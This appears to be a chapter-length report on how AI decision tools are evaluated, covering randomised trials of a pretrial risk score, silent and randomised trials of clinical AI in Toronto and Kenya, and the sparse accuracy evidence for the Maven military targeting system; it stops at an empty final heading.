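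Whether the PSA alone is worse overall therefore depends on how bad unnecessary bail is. The commissioners were clearly better if unnecessary bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower weights the result was ambiguous, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. A longer preprint of the same paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives a threshold of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent offences. The paper's conclusion that algorithms alone do worse than the judge is well supported for violent offences, but for new arrests in general it depends on judging unnecessary bail to be the worse mistake.

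The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and asked it to decide. It too would have ordered more unnecessary bail than the commissioners, though this is little evidence about current models. The researchers then looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help, and the best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with both fairly high scores and the violence flag. This would prevent about one mistake per 100 cases.

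### Why the advice made no difference

In January 2024, Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that 28% of cases with the PSA led to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of cases without it, a difference that was not significant. The PSA also did not significantly change violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

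Commissioners' decisions did change when they saw the PSA. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, they gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% without the PSA to 30% with it. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

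Danser and colleagues suggest that the PSA didn't predict risk well in Dane County. Defendants with higher scores for missing court were only slightly more likely to miss it. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. If commissioners kept the riskiest of the high-scoring defendants in jail, the PSA, like tool B, could have looked worse than it was. The researchers say their evidence on this point is not conclusive.

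Their other explanation is that bail has little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with bail. If so, even a perfect tool that required bail from exactly those defendants would prevent misconduct by only about five in 100, compared with requiring no bail. This estimate also depends on statistical assumptions.

Some defendants in the trial probably knew that the court had seen their scores, a weakness that randomisation couldn't fix. In the hearing that Urban Milwaukee describes, the commissioner mentioned the PSA aloud in front of the defendant. The county also told defendants that they were in a study (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). This knowledge would bias the results only if it changed what defendants did later, which seems unlikely.

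The result fits the wider evidence. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Predicting what bail would change

If bail changes the behaviour of only a few people, a court needs to know who they are. A risk score doesn't identify them, because it predicts only what defendants will do if released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that also account for what would happen with bail, and divides defendants into four types.

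| Type | If released without bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A risk score does not distinguish "preventable" from "hopeless" defendants, since both would be arrested again if released. A triage score would estimate the probability that a defendant is of each type, and the court would then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

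Suppose Alex and Sam each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released. Bail would reduce Alex's chance to 10% but leave Sam's at 40%. If a new arrest costs 1 and bail costs 0.2, the expected costs are:

| Defendant | Release | Cash bail | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Bail |
| Sam | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 | Release |

They would get the same risk score, but bail is worth its cost only for Alex.

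A court can also add a loss for regret, which applies when the other decision would have turned out well. For example, it might consider bail especially bad if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can see both outcomes for the same person, so the researchers can't count how many defendants have each combination of outcomes. They therefore require the loss to be additive, meaning that it is the sum of one part that depends on the outcome of the judge's decision and another that depends on the outcome of the alternative. They can then calculate the expected loss from the average outcomes under each decision alone.

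Oddly, this restriction means that in the version the researchers tested, releasing a safe defendant can also carry a cost for regret, because bail would have turned out well too. They also acknowledge that with only two decisions and two outcomes, a court could make the same decisions by choosing ordinary costs without regret. The idea of regret may still help a court decide what it values.

### Judges in Utah and the cost of bail

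Imai and colleagues applied their method to a second randomised trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there decided without a hearing, so defendants could not hear a judge mention their scores. The judges used the charges, a police officer's sworn statement, any criminal records they chose to look up online and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA.

The researchers obtained the same documents and used a language model to turn the officers' statements into data. They needed this detail because their method, unlike the simpler comparison in Dane County, assumes that they have all the information that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption is more plausible when judges decide from documents than when they decide in a courtroom, though a judge could still have found something online that the researchers missed.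 The method also assumes that every kind of defendant had some chance of receiving each decision. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the data can't show how those defendants would behave if released.

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. When Utah judges did not see the PSA, they released 18% of defendants without cash bail, although it recommended this for 66%. When they saw it, they released 24%. The PSA's scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but local frameworks and judges differ, so a trial in one county is weak evidence about how the advice will change decisions in another.

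Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depended on the losses the researchers assigned. Judges who saw the PSA required bail less often, so assigning a larger loss to bail widened the range of other values for which decisions made with the PSA were better. A small loss for regret generally widened that range further, but the effect faded as the loss increased. The comparison became more ambiguous when the researchers let the losses depend on whether bail had prevented anything.

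They also searched for the best simple rule for deciding who should pay bail. Under some sets of costs, this rule required much less bail than the judges had, and a rule based on risk alone could give quite a different answer. The results depend heavily on which costs are chosen. The paper presents a method but no score that a court could use.

### What counts as a good outcome

Court records usually include missed dates and new arrests but seldom the harms of detention. Advancing Pretrial's *pretrial research in 2025 covers broad array of system practices* lists some of these harms: people in jail lose jobs and housing, and their mental health can get worse. Another of its reviews, *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, describes research linking detention before trial to harsher sentences. If a court measures only missed dates and new arrests before trial, it can get a perfect record by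 detaining everyone. The Dane County trial improved on most records by counting days in jail, but it did not measure how those days harmed defendants.

The outcomes courts do record can also be misleading. A new arrest counts against a defendant even if they later turn out to be innocent. Someone who misses court because of a childcare problem counts the same as someone who flees, though a text message or a bus ticket might help the first person more than bail would.

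*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes one response, which is to assign an explicit weight to each outcome and to detention itself. In the early Dane County analysis, the PSA's advice appeared too severe unless the county gave enough weight to missed court dates and new crimes. Imai and colleagues want decision-makers to choose weights that reflect their own values.

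Stating the weight given to each harm is better than leaving it unstated, because any rule for releasing defendants involves a trade-off between harms. A defence lawyer who thinks unnecessary bail is twice as bad as a release followed by a new arrest can use the 1.78 threshold to see what the Dane County evidence implies. But these weights are stated rather than measured, and a court could choose ones that justify what it already does. Reporting results for a wide range of weights, as both research teams did, makes this harder.

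### What courts ask for before using a tool

American courts don't seem to share a standard for adopting or renewing these tools. The most common check is a validation study, which compares scores with later outcomes in local records. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* says that these studies also test the PSA's accuracy across race and gender, and that their consistent results justify confidence in the PSA when it is used alongside professional judgement. For example, PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports AUROCs for the PSA in a South Dakota county and breaks down its predictions by race and gender.

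A validation study helps show whether the scores suit local defendants. But it can check the scores only for people who were out of jail for at least part of the time, so it has the same gap as the example of 100 defendants. It also doesn't test whether judges make better decisions when they see the scores.

Dane County went further than most by running a trial, but it didn't wait for the results. Clark-Bernhardt announced that the court would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. A county committee was to keep monitoring it and review the local framework. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* accepts that the PSA failed to bring the hoped-for improvements, but says commissioners may still use it, though they don't have to follow it. The review sets no result that the PSA must achieve to stay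 in use. It also says that the council had been on hiatus for more than a year for lack of staff, and that its committee on pretrial reform had been unable to meet.

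## Buying AI for hospitals and clinics: demonstrations, silent trials and patient outcomes

Few buyers of AI run a randomised trial, as Dane County did with its risk score. A hospital shopping for a diagnostic tool usually starts with a sales presentation and an accuracy figure. It can then ask how the vendor got the figure, run the tool on its own patients without showing clinicians the results, and compare patients whose clinicians see the tool's advice with patients whose clinicians don't. A chain of clinics in Kenya made that comparison with a tool built on a language model. Doctors who read the clinicians' notes found fewer mistakes when clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

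### Where the right answers came from

*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes 11 months inside a large healthcare organisation whose managers were piloting five AI tools. Developers had promised impressive results for all five, but several did extremely poorly in the pilots. The article doesn't name the tools or give their scores, so it is useful mainly for its account of what the managers asked.

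One tool, which classified mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign, had made headlines by outperforming every radiologist in a test. While planning their pilot, the managers asked what the developers had used as ground truth, and were shocked to learn that a panel of radiologists had judged each case from a single mammogram, the same image that the tool received. In practice, radiologists check their judgements against biopsies. If there is no biopsy, they compare several kinds of image over several appointments, examine the patient and consider her family history.

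Suppose 10 women in a test have cancer, but three of the tumours can't be seen on a single mammogram, so the panel labels only seven women as having cancer. A tool that always agrees with the panel gets a perfect score despite missing three cancers. A better tool that found all 10 would score lower, because the three extra cancers would count as false alarms.

More reliable answers to check an AI against are harder to get. Most women never have a biopsy, and those who do had something suspicious on their scans, so a test that uses only biopsies has selective labels, meaning it leaves out women whose scans looked normal. The diagnosis in the patient's file is easy to get but may be wrong. If a patient gets worse and goes to another clinic, the first clinic's records can make it look as if the treatment worked.

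Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask their own experts how they would check such a decision, and to compare that standard with the vendor's. They consider it a serious warning if the vendor is reluctant to discuss this. In this case, the managers decided to design a new tool with their own data scientists, using better labels.

### Agreement with doctors

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is the best-known system that hospitals judged by its agreement with doctors. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train it. In 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues reported that its advice agreed with a panel of cancer specialists in Bengaluru, India, for 93% of 638 breast cancers. They counted a case as agreement if the panel's choice was among the treatments that Watson recommended or listed for consideration. To allow for newer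 treatments, the panel also reviewed its decisions in the cases where it had disagreed with Watson. It didn't review the cases where it had agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate.

A hospital with a good cancer panel would gain from Watson mainly when the two disagreed and Watson was right, and an agreement score counts those cases as failures. Agreement is worth more to a hospital with no cancer specialists, which might want the panel's usual answer. But agreement doesn't show that patients live longer. Later in 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and training that relied on a small number of invented cases. When IBM later withdrew the product, no trial had shown that it improved patients' outcomes.

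Evaluators of newer systems often use the same kind of ground truth. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 789 published evaluations of language models that involved treatment planning or recommendations, and found that 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion. They also use HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, to show how little can be learned from agreement. The language model GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers in this test, and OpenAI checked its grades against those of doctors. On 5,105 judgements of whether an answer was free of factual errors, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But nobody had established which judgements were correct, so the same figures would fit if GPT-4.1 were right 66% of the time and the doctors 88%, or if GPT-4.1 were always right and the doctors were right 78.5% of the time.

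Guidelines have a different weakness, which is that they rarely cover a patient's particular history. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose heart drug, diltiazem, was making her legs swell. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and it was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, it followed the guidelines for her heart condition and advised more furosemide. Because critics chose this case, it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

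### A silent trial, step by step

Even a well-labelled test from elsewhere may not predict how well a tool will work in a particular hospital, as the Epic Sepsis Model's results showed. A silent trial tests the tool on the hospital's own patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. Many swollen kidneys get better without surgery, but doctors may scan a child every few months for years and sometimes order painful tests.

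A research team first ran the model on current cases, using images from each clinic visit from August to December 2020. The team hid the predictions from the doctors, who treated the children as usual. It later compared the predictions with the surgeons' decisions about which children to operate on.

The team also needed a threshold, the score above which the model predicts surgery. Doctors considered a missed obstruction especially harmful, so the team set it using earlier data, aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys.

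| Test of the image-only model | Kidney scans | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, random fifth set aside | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after converting the images | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

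In the first silent trial, the model predicted surgery for every kidney. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model this information raised its AUROC only to 0.51. The model failed mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new ones as JPEGs restored most of the accuracy.

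The third row of the table isn't an independent test, because the researchers had tried several fixes on the same images. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new images. At the rates in the last row, the model would have flagged about 380 kidneys, and surgeons operated on about one in five of those. It caught more than the researchers' target of 90% of obstructed kidneys, so they could probably have avoided some false alarms by setting a higher threshold.

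Kwong and colleagues checked more than accuracy before deciding whether the model was ready for doctors to use. They asked families what they thought of AI in their care, checked that a new user could get a prediction in under a minute, and compared results by sex, postcode and make of scanner. The model caught every obstructed kidney among the girls, but the second trial included only six. They scored the model against surgeons' decisions, which are an imperfect ground truth because a prediction of surgery would count as correct even if the operation was unnecessary.

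Many silent trials check less than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, February 2026) found 75 silent trials among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported statistics such as AUROC or positive predictive value. Far fewer described checking the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth on site, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The 75 trials also reported relatively little about how staff would use the tool or whether anyone had consulted patients.

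No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international project called CANAIRI is developing some. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project and argued that hospitals should also use silent trials to test data security, fairness to local patients and how well the tool fits into daily work. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool.

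A mandatory silent trial would have caught the file-format error in Toronto. It could not have shown whether doctors would trust the predictions, ignore them or order more tests because of them, since doctors don't see the predictions during a silent trial.

### Warnings that clinicians ignored

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, tested how its staff would respond to an AI tool called AI Consult by switching it on for half of them. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

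*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose which officers within each clinic got the tool. It ran the tool silently for the others and recorded the warnings they would have seen.

At first, the tool seemed to make little difference. The last signal was still red in 35–40% of visits, whether or not officers could see it. Penda found that the tool responded too slowly when many officers used it at once. Some officers were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was too late to change the prescription. Penda made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red signal then fell to 20% with the tool but stayed at 40% without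 it.

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers March and April, after Penda had begun its campaign. The error rates were calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
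|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which wasn't significant. The later results are therefore evidence for the tool together with the coaching, and a clinic that bought only the tool might benefit less.

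The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs who rated the same visit was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A more serious concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end, officers with the tool wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters against 490, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

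Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. About 96% of the patients who answered felt better, even though the physicians had found treatment errors in about half of all visits. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, so a call after eight days would miss the effects of most errors.

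Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of good care. Patients given a medicine that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere for help than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed.

Penda's safety reports included one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings that were hidden from the officer. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. The tool wasn't displaying warnings reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Two deaths are too few to show whether the tool saves lives, but the first shows that a silent trial can put patients at risk by hiding good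 advice from clinicians.

### What happened to patients in the randomised trial

An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said she would have sent the child home on any other day, but credited AI Consult with helping her catch the problem, which a specialist confirmed was a heart defect. Like other demonstrations, her story can't show how often the tool helps.

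*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Researchers who didn't know which group the patients were in telephoned them after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with only about 1%. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure.

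Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other, while a second had 90 and 585.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio with AI Consult (95% interval) | Better if |
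|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Below 1 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) | Below 1 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | Above 1 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | Above 1 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | Above 1 |

The trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Its best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate held for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, it would mean about 2,000 fewer failures a year. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and it had too few patients to confirm a smaller improvement.

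Again, the notes were better but patient outcomes did not clearly change. The tool may have improved the writing more than the care, or better care may have prevented problems that would have appeared only after 14 days. The antibiotic result covers too few patients to tell which explanation is right.

Officers also made limited use of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20% fully and 57% partly. And the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably learned from it. In the earlier study, officers with the tool had gradually triggered fewer red warnings on their first attempt. If those habits lasted, they would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

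### Slow trials and changing models

Kaul and Khurshid argue that the purpose of medical AI is to improve treatment outcomes, and that developers should train and test it on those outcomes. Penda's results support testing on outcomes, because anyone who had seen only the physicians' ratings would have expected a clearer benefit to patients than the trial found.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* argues that conventional randomised trials are too slow and too rigid to rely on for AI tools that keep changing, and proposes combining continuous monitoring with trials that can adapt as they run. Agweyu and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably do better than the version of GPT-4o they tested.

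In their own trial, enrolment took 12 weeks, and the last patient's follow-up should have ended about two weeks later. The researchers submitted their paper in December 2025, and it came out on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Most of the delay therefore came after data collection ended, and Penda itself could have acted on the results sooner.

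The researchers were advised that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take almost two and a half years. The earlier study used routine records and gathered visits fast enough to reach 100,000 in just over six months, but it had outcome data for only about four in ten patients. A clinic that wants quick answers about deaths and hospital admissions would need both the earlier study's pace and the trial's follow-up.

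Kaul and Khurshid's main proposal for testing avoids the wait. They want developers to have models predict the results of finished randomised trials, a test that could be repeated for every new version. Like other backtests, this one would risk leakage, because the published results may be in a model's training data. It would also test a model's knowledge of treatments, whereas Penda's difficulty was getting busy officers to act on mostly sound advice.

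Cheaper tests can still reduce the number of trials needed. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation as ways to choose and check a model before an expensive randomised trial. If a tool changes often, a clinic could randomise access to the current version and keep comparing patients with and without access as the tool is updated. This would measure the effect of the tool as the clinic maintains it, but would give less evidence about any single version.

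### Who decides that a tool is ready

New medicines in Britain usually need evidence from randomised trials before the health service adopts them widely. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts this with a £10 billion NHS programme, much of whose expected benefit comes from AI tools. Some doctors aren't waiting for trials either. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites an American Medical Association survey from March 2026 in which 35% of doctors said they used generative AI for direct patient care.

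Hospitals and clinics therefore set most of the conditions themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues would allow a pilot only if the tool's ground truth closely resembles the standard experts use to judge their own decisions. The Toronto team requires a silent trial, then a clinical evaluation in which doctors see the tool's output.

Penda began with an audit in 2024, when its quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the 3/n rule, that was consistent with harmful advice in up to 3% of cases, or 12,000 visits a year if Penda used the tool for every patient. Penda's leaders judged this good enough for a wider pilot because officers would still make every decision. The leaders also reviewed safety reports during the pilot. Before the randomised trial, Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool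 was outside its remit.

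## Maven and military targeting: demonstrations of speed, few published outcomes

The published evidence about the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI software for finding and striking targets, shows mainly how fast it works. Very little of it shows how often its recommendations are right. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because outcomes are hard to check. Penda's researchers could phone patients to ask whether they had recovered, but an armed force usually can't visit a building it has just bombed, and the people who knew who was inside may be dead.

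### What Maven recommends

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting software, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on a single map. In 2024, the American military command for the Middle East was feeding the software data from 179 sources.

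Maven's image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each object that may be a target, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven also outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue and suggests which munitions to use. Language models, which have included Anthropic's Claude, help analysts find patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

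Maven's recommendations go to intelligence analysts and to the officers who plan and order strikes. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

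### Speed, volume and accuracy

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator goes from a yellow box to a strike order without changing programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems. The demonstrations are good evidence that the steps can work together, but a demonstration may show something that doesn't exist yet. CSIS notes that a 2023 Palantir video of an AI assistant proposing battle plans showed capabilities the company was still planning.

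At a Palantir conference in March 2026, the head of the agency that then supplied Maven's image-recognition models said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people split the checking, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

An assessment of the 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon army exercises found that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is evidence about how much labour Maven saves, but it compares an exercise with a real war, and CSIS quotes no error rate for either team.

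The largest figures come from the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons are hard to reconcile unless they count different things, and neither separates Maven's contribution from the effect of having more aircraft or missiles available.

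The only public accuracy figures for Maven seem to be from 2024. Press reports that year said it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that runs Scarlet Dragon. Maven did worse outside deserts, which made up much of its training data. Those results are out of date because the models have changed. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no newer accuracy figure.

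| Published figure | Kind of evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Statement at a Palantir conference | Speed |
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | Exercises, 2023–2024 | Labour saved |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Combat, 2026 | Volume |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Combat, 2026 | Volume |
| 60% of objects identified correctly, against 84% for analysts | Tests reported in 2024 | Accuracy |

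Even the last row measures only whether Maven recognised objects, not whether striking them was right or how often people caught its mistakes before anyone fired. The volume of targets makes the missing error rate more important. If 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 mistaken strikes, and 10% would be 1,300.

Publicity for other military AI experiments also tends to emphasize speed. *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack from 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (Osborn, 2026) describes a series of experiments called DASH. The Air Force wanted to assess the AI's quality, among other things, but the headline result is the time saved.

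### What strike records can and can't show

To track Maven's outcomes, the military would need to record every recommendation, including rejected ones, along with what people decided, what the weapon hit, and what anyone later learned about who or what was there.

Part of such a log already exists. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation describes a database called the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository. It collects mission reports, video and weapons data from strikes in the Middle East and Africa, and its developers want to add information from operational chat logs. Another program will use each strike's identification number to track it through later assessments. The aim is to collect information on every strike, mainly to check the tools that predict what a weapon will do to a target and to support training. Linking each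 entry to the AI recommendation behind it would make the database much more useful for judging Maven.

A strike log still has selective labels. If an analyst rejects a yellow box, nobody strikes the object and often nobody finds out what it was, so the log would omit cases in which Maven was right and the analyst was wrong. It would also omit targets that neither of them noticed, unless they later revealed themselves, for example by launching a missile.

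After a strike, analysts usually judge the result through battle damage assessment, using images and other intelligence to estimate what the weapon destroyed and whether another strike is needed. This can show that a building collapsed, but often not who was in it. If analysts mistook a school bus for a troop carrier in drone video, they may see a destroyed troop carrier in the video of the strike. The ground truth is then little better than the original judgement. This problem also arose when radiologists labelled cancers from the same mammogram the AI received.

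The bombing of Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025 shows how a strike can count as a success without testing the choice of target. The Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the bombs had hit their aimpoints and worked as intended, and stopped overseeing the weapon. These findings are good evidence that the bomb works, but they would have been equally good evidence if the sites had been empty.

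Civilian harm investigators ask the question that damage assessments often leave out, but they usually start only after someone reports a death. A strike on an empty warehouse that the AI had labelled an arms depot may therefore never be investigated. Investigators may also be unable to reach the site. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported, so anyone who had scored the strike before then would have counted it as a success.

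Results also depend on the standard of proof. In October 2026, UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* described AFRICOM's review of 10 to 12 reported deaths in a Somali town in November 2025. The command confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area, but said the evidence didn't show that they had more likely than not caused the deaths. It didn't say whether it had interviewed survivors. A monitoring network led by the UN's refugee agency had recorded 12 civilian deaths over three days of fighting and air strikes, but its data couldn't show who was responsible for each death. No public evidence links Maven to this case.

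Different standards for counting civilian deaths can produce very different totals. The command accepts that its operations in Somalia have killed six civilians, while the monitoring group Airwars estimates up to 170, according to *Guardian* figures cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"). The command's figure is probably too low because it leaves out deaths the command can't confirm. The Airwars figure is an upper estimate that includes suspected cases. A Maven error rate based on the Airwars count could be many times higher than one based on the command's.

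### One detection and one country

Maven's role in a disputed strike is rarely public. One exception came during the 2019 raid in Syria on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to report that Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

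This detection would pass an image-recognition test, because there was a vehicle. The dispute is about whether the people in it were a threat, which a yellow box can't show. If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly and still helped cause a terrible mistake.

Airwars describes a larger case that is also unresolved. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official in the command responsible said Maven had helped identify the targets. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites. Without records for each target, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven suggested those sites or whether an analyst had checked them.

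Shabibi also tried to judge Maven by its results in Somalia, where the military introduced it in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm increased, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. This is one of the few attempts to compare outcomes before and after Maven's arrival, but the list of strikes that used Maven is classified, so he couldn't compare strikes with and without it. As with the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, something else may have changed at the same time, such as the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, so the comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase.

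### Planted targets

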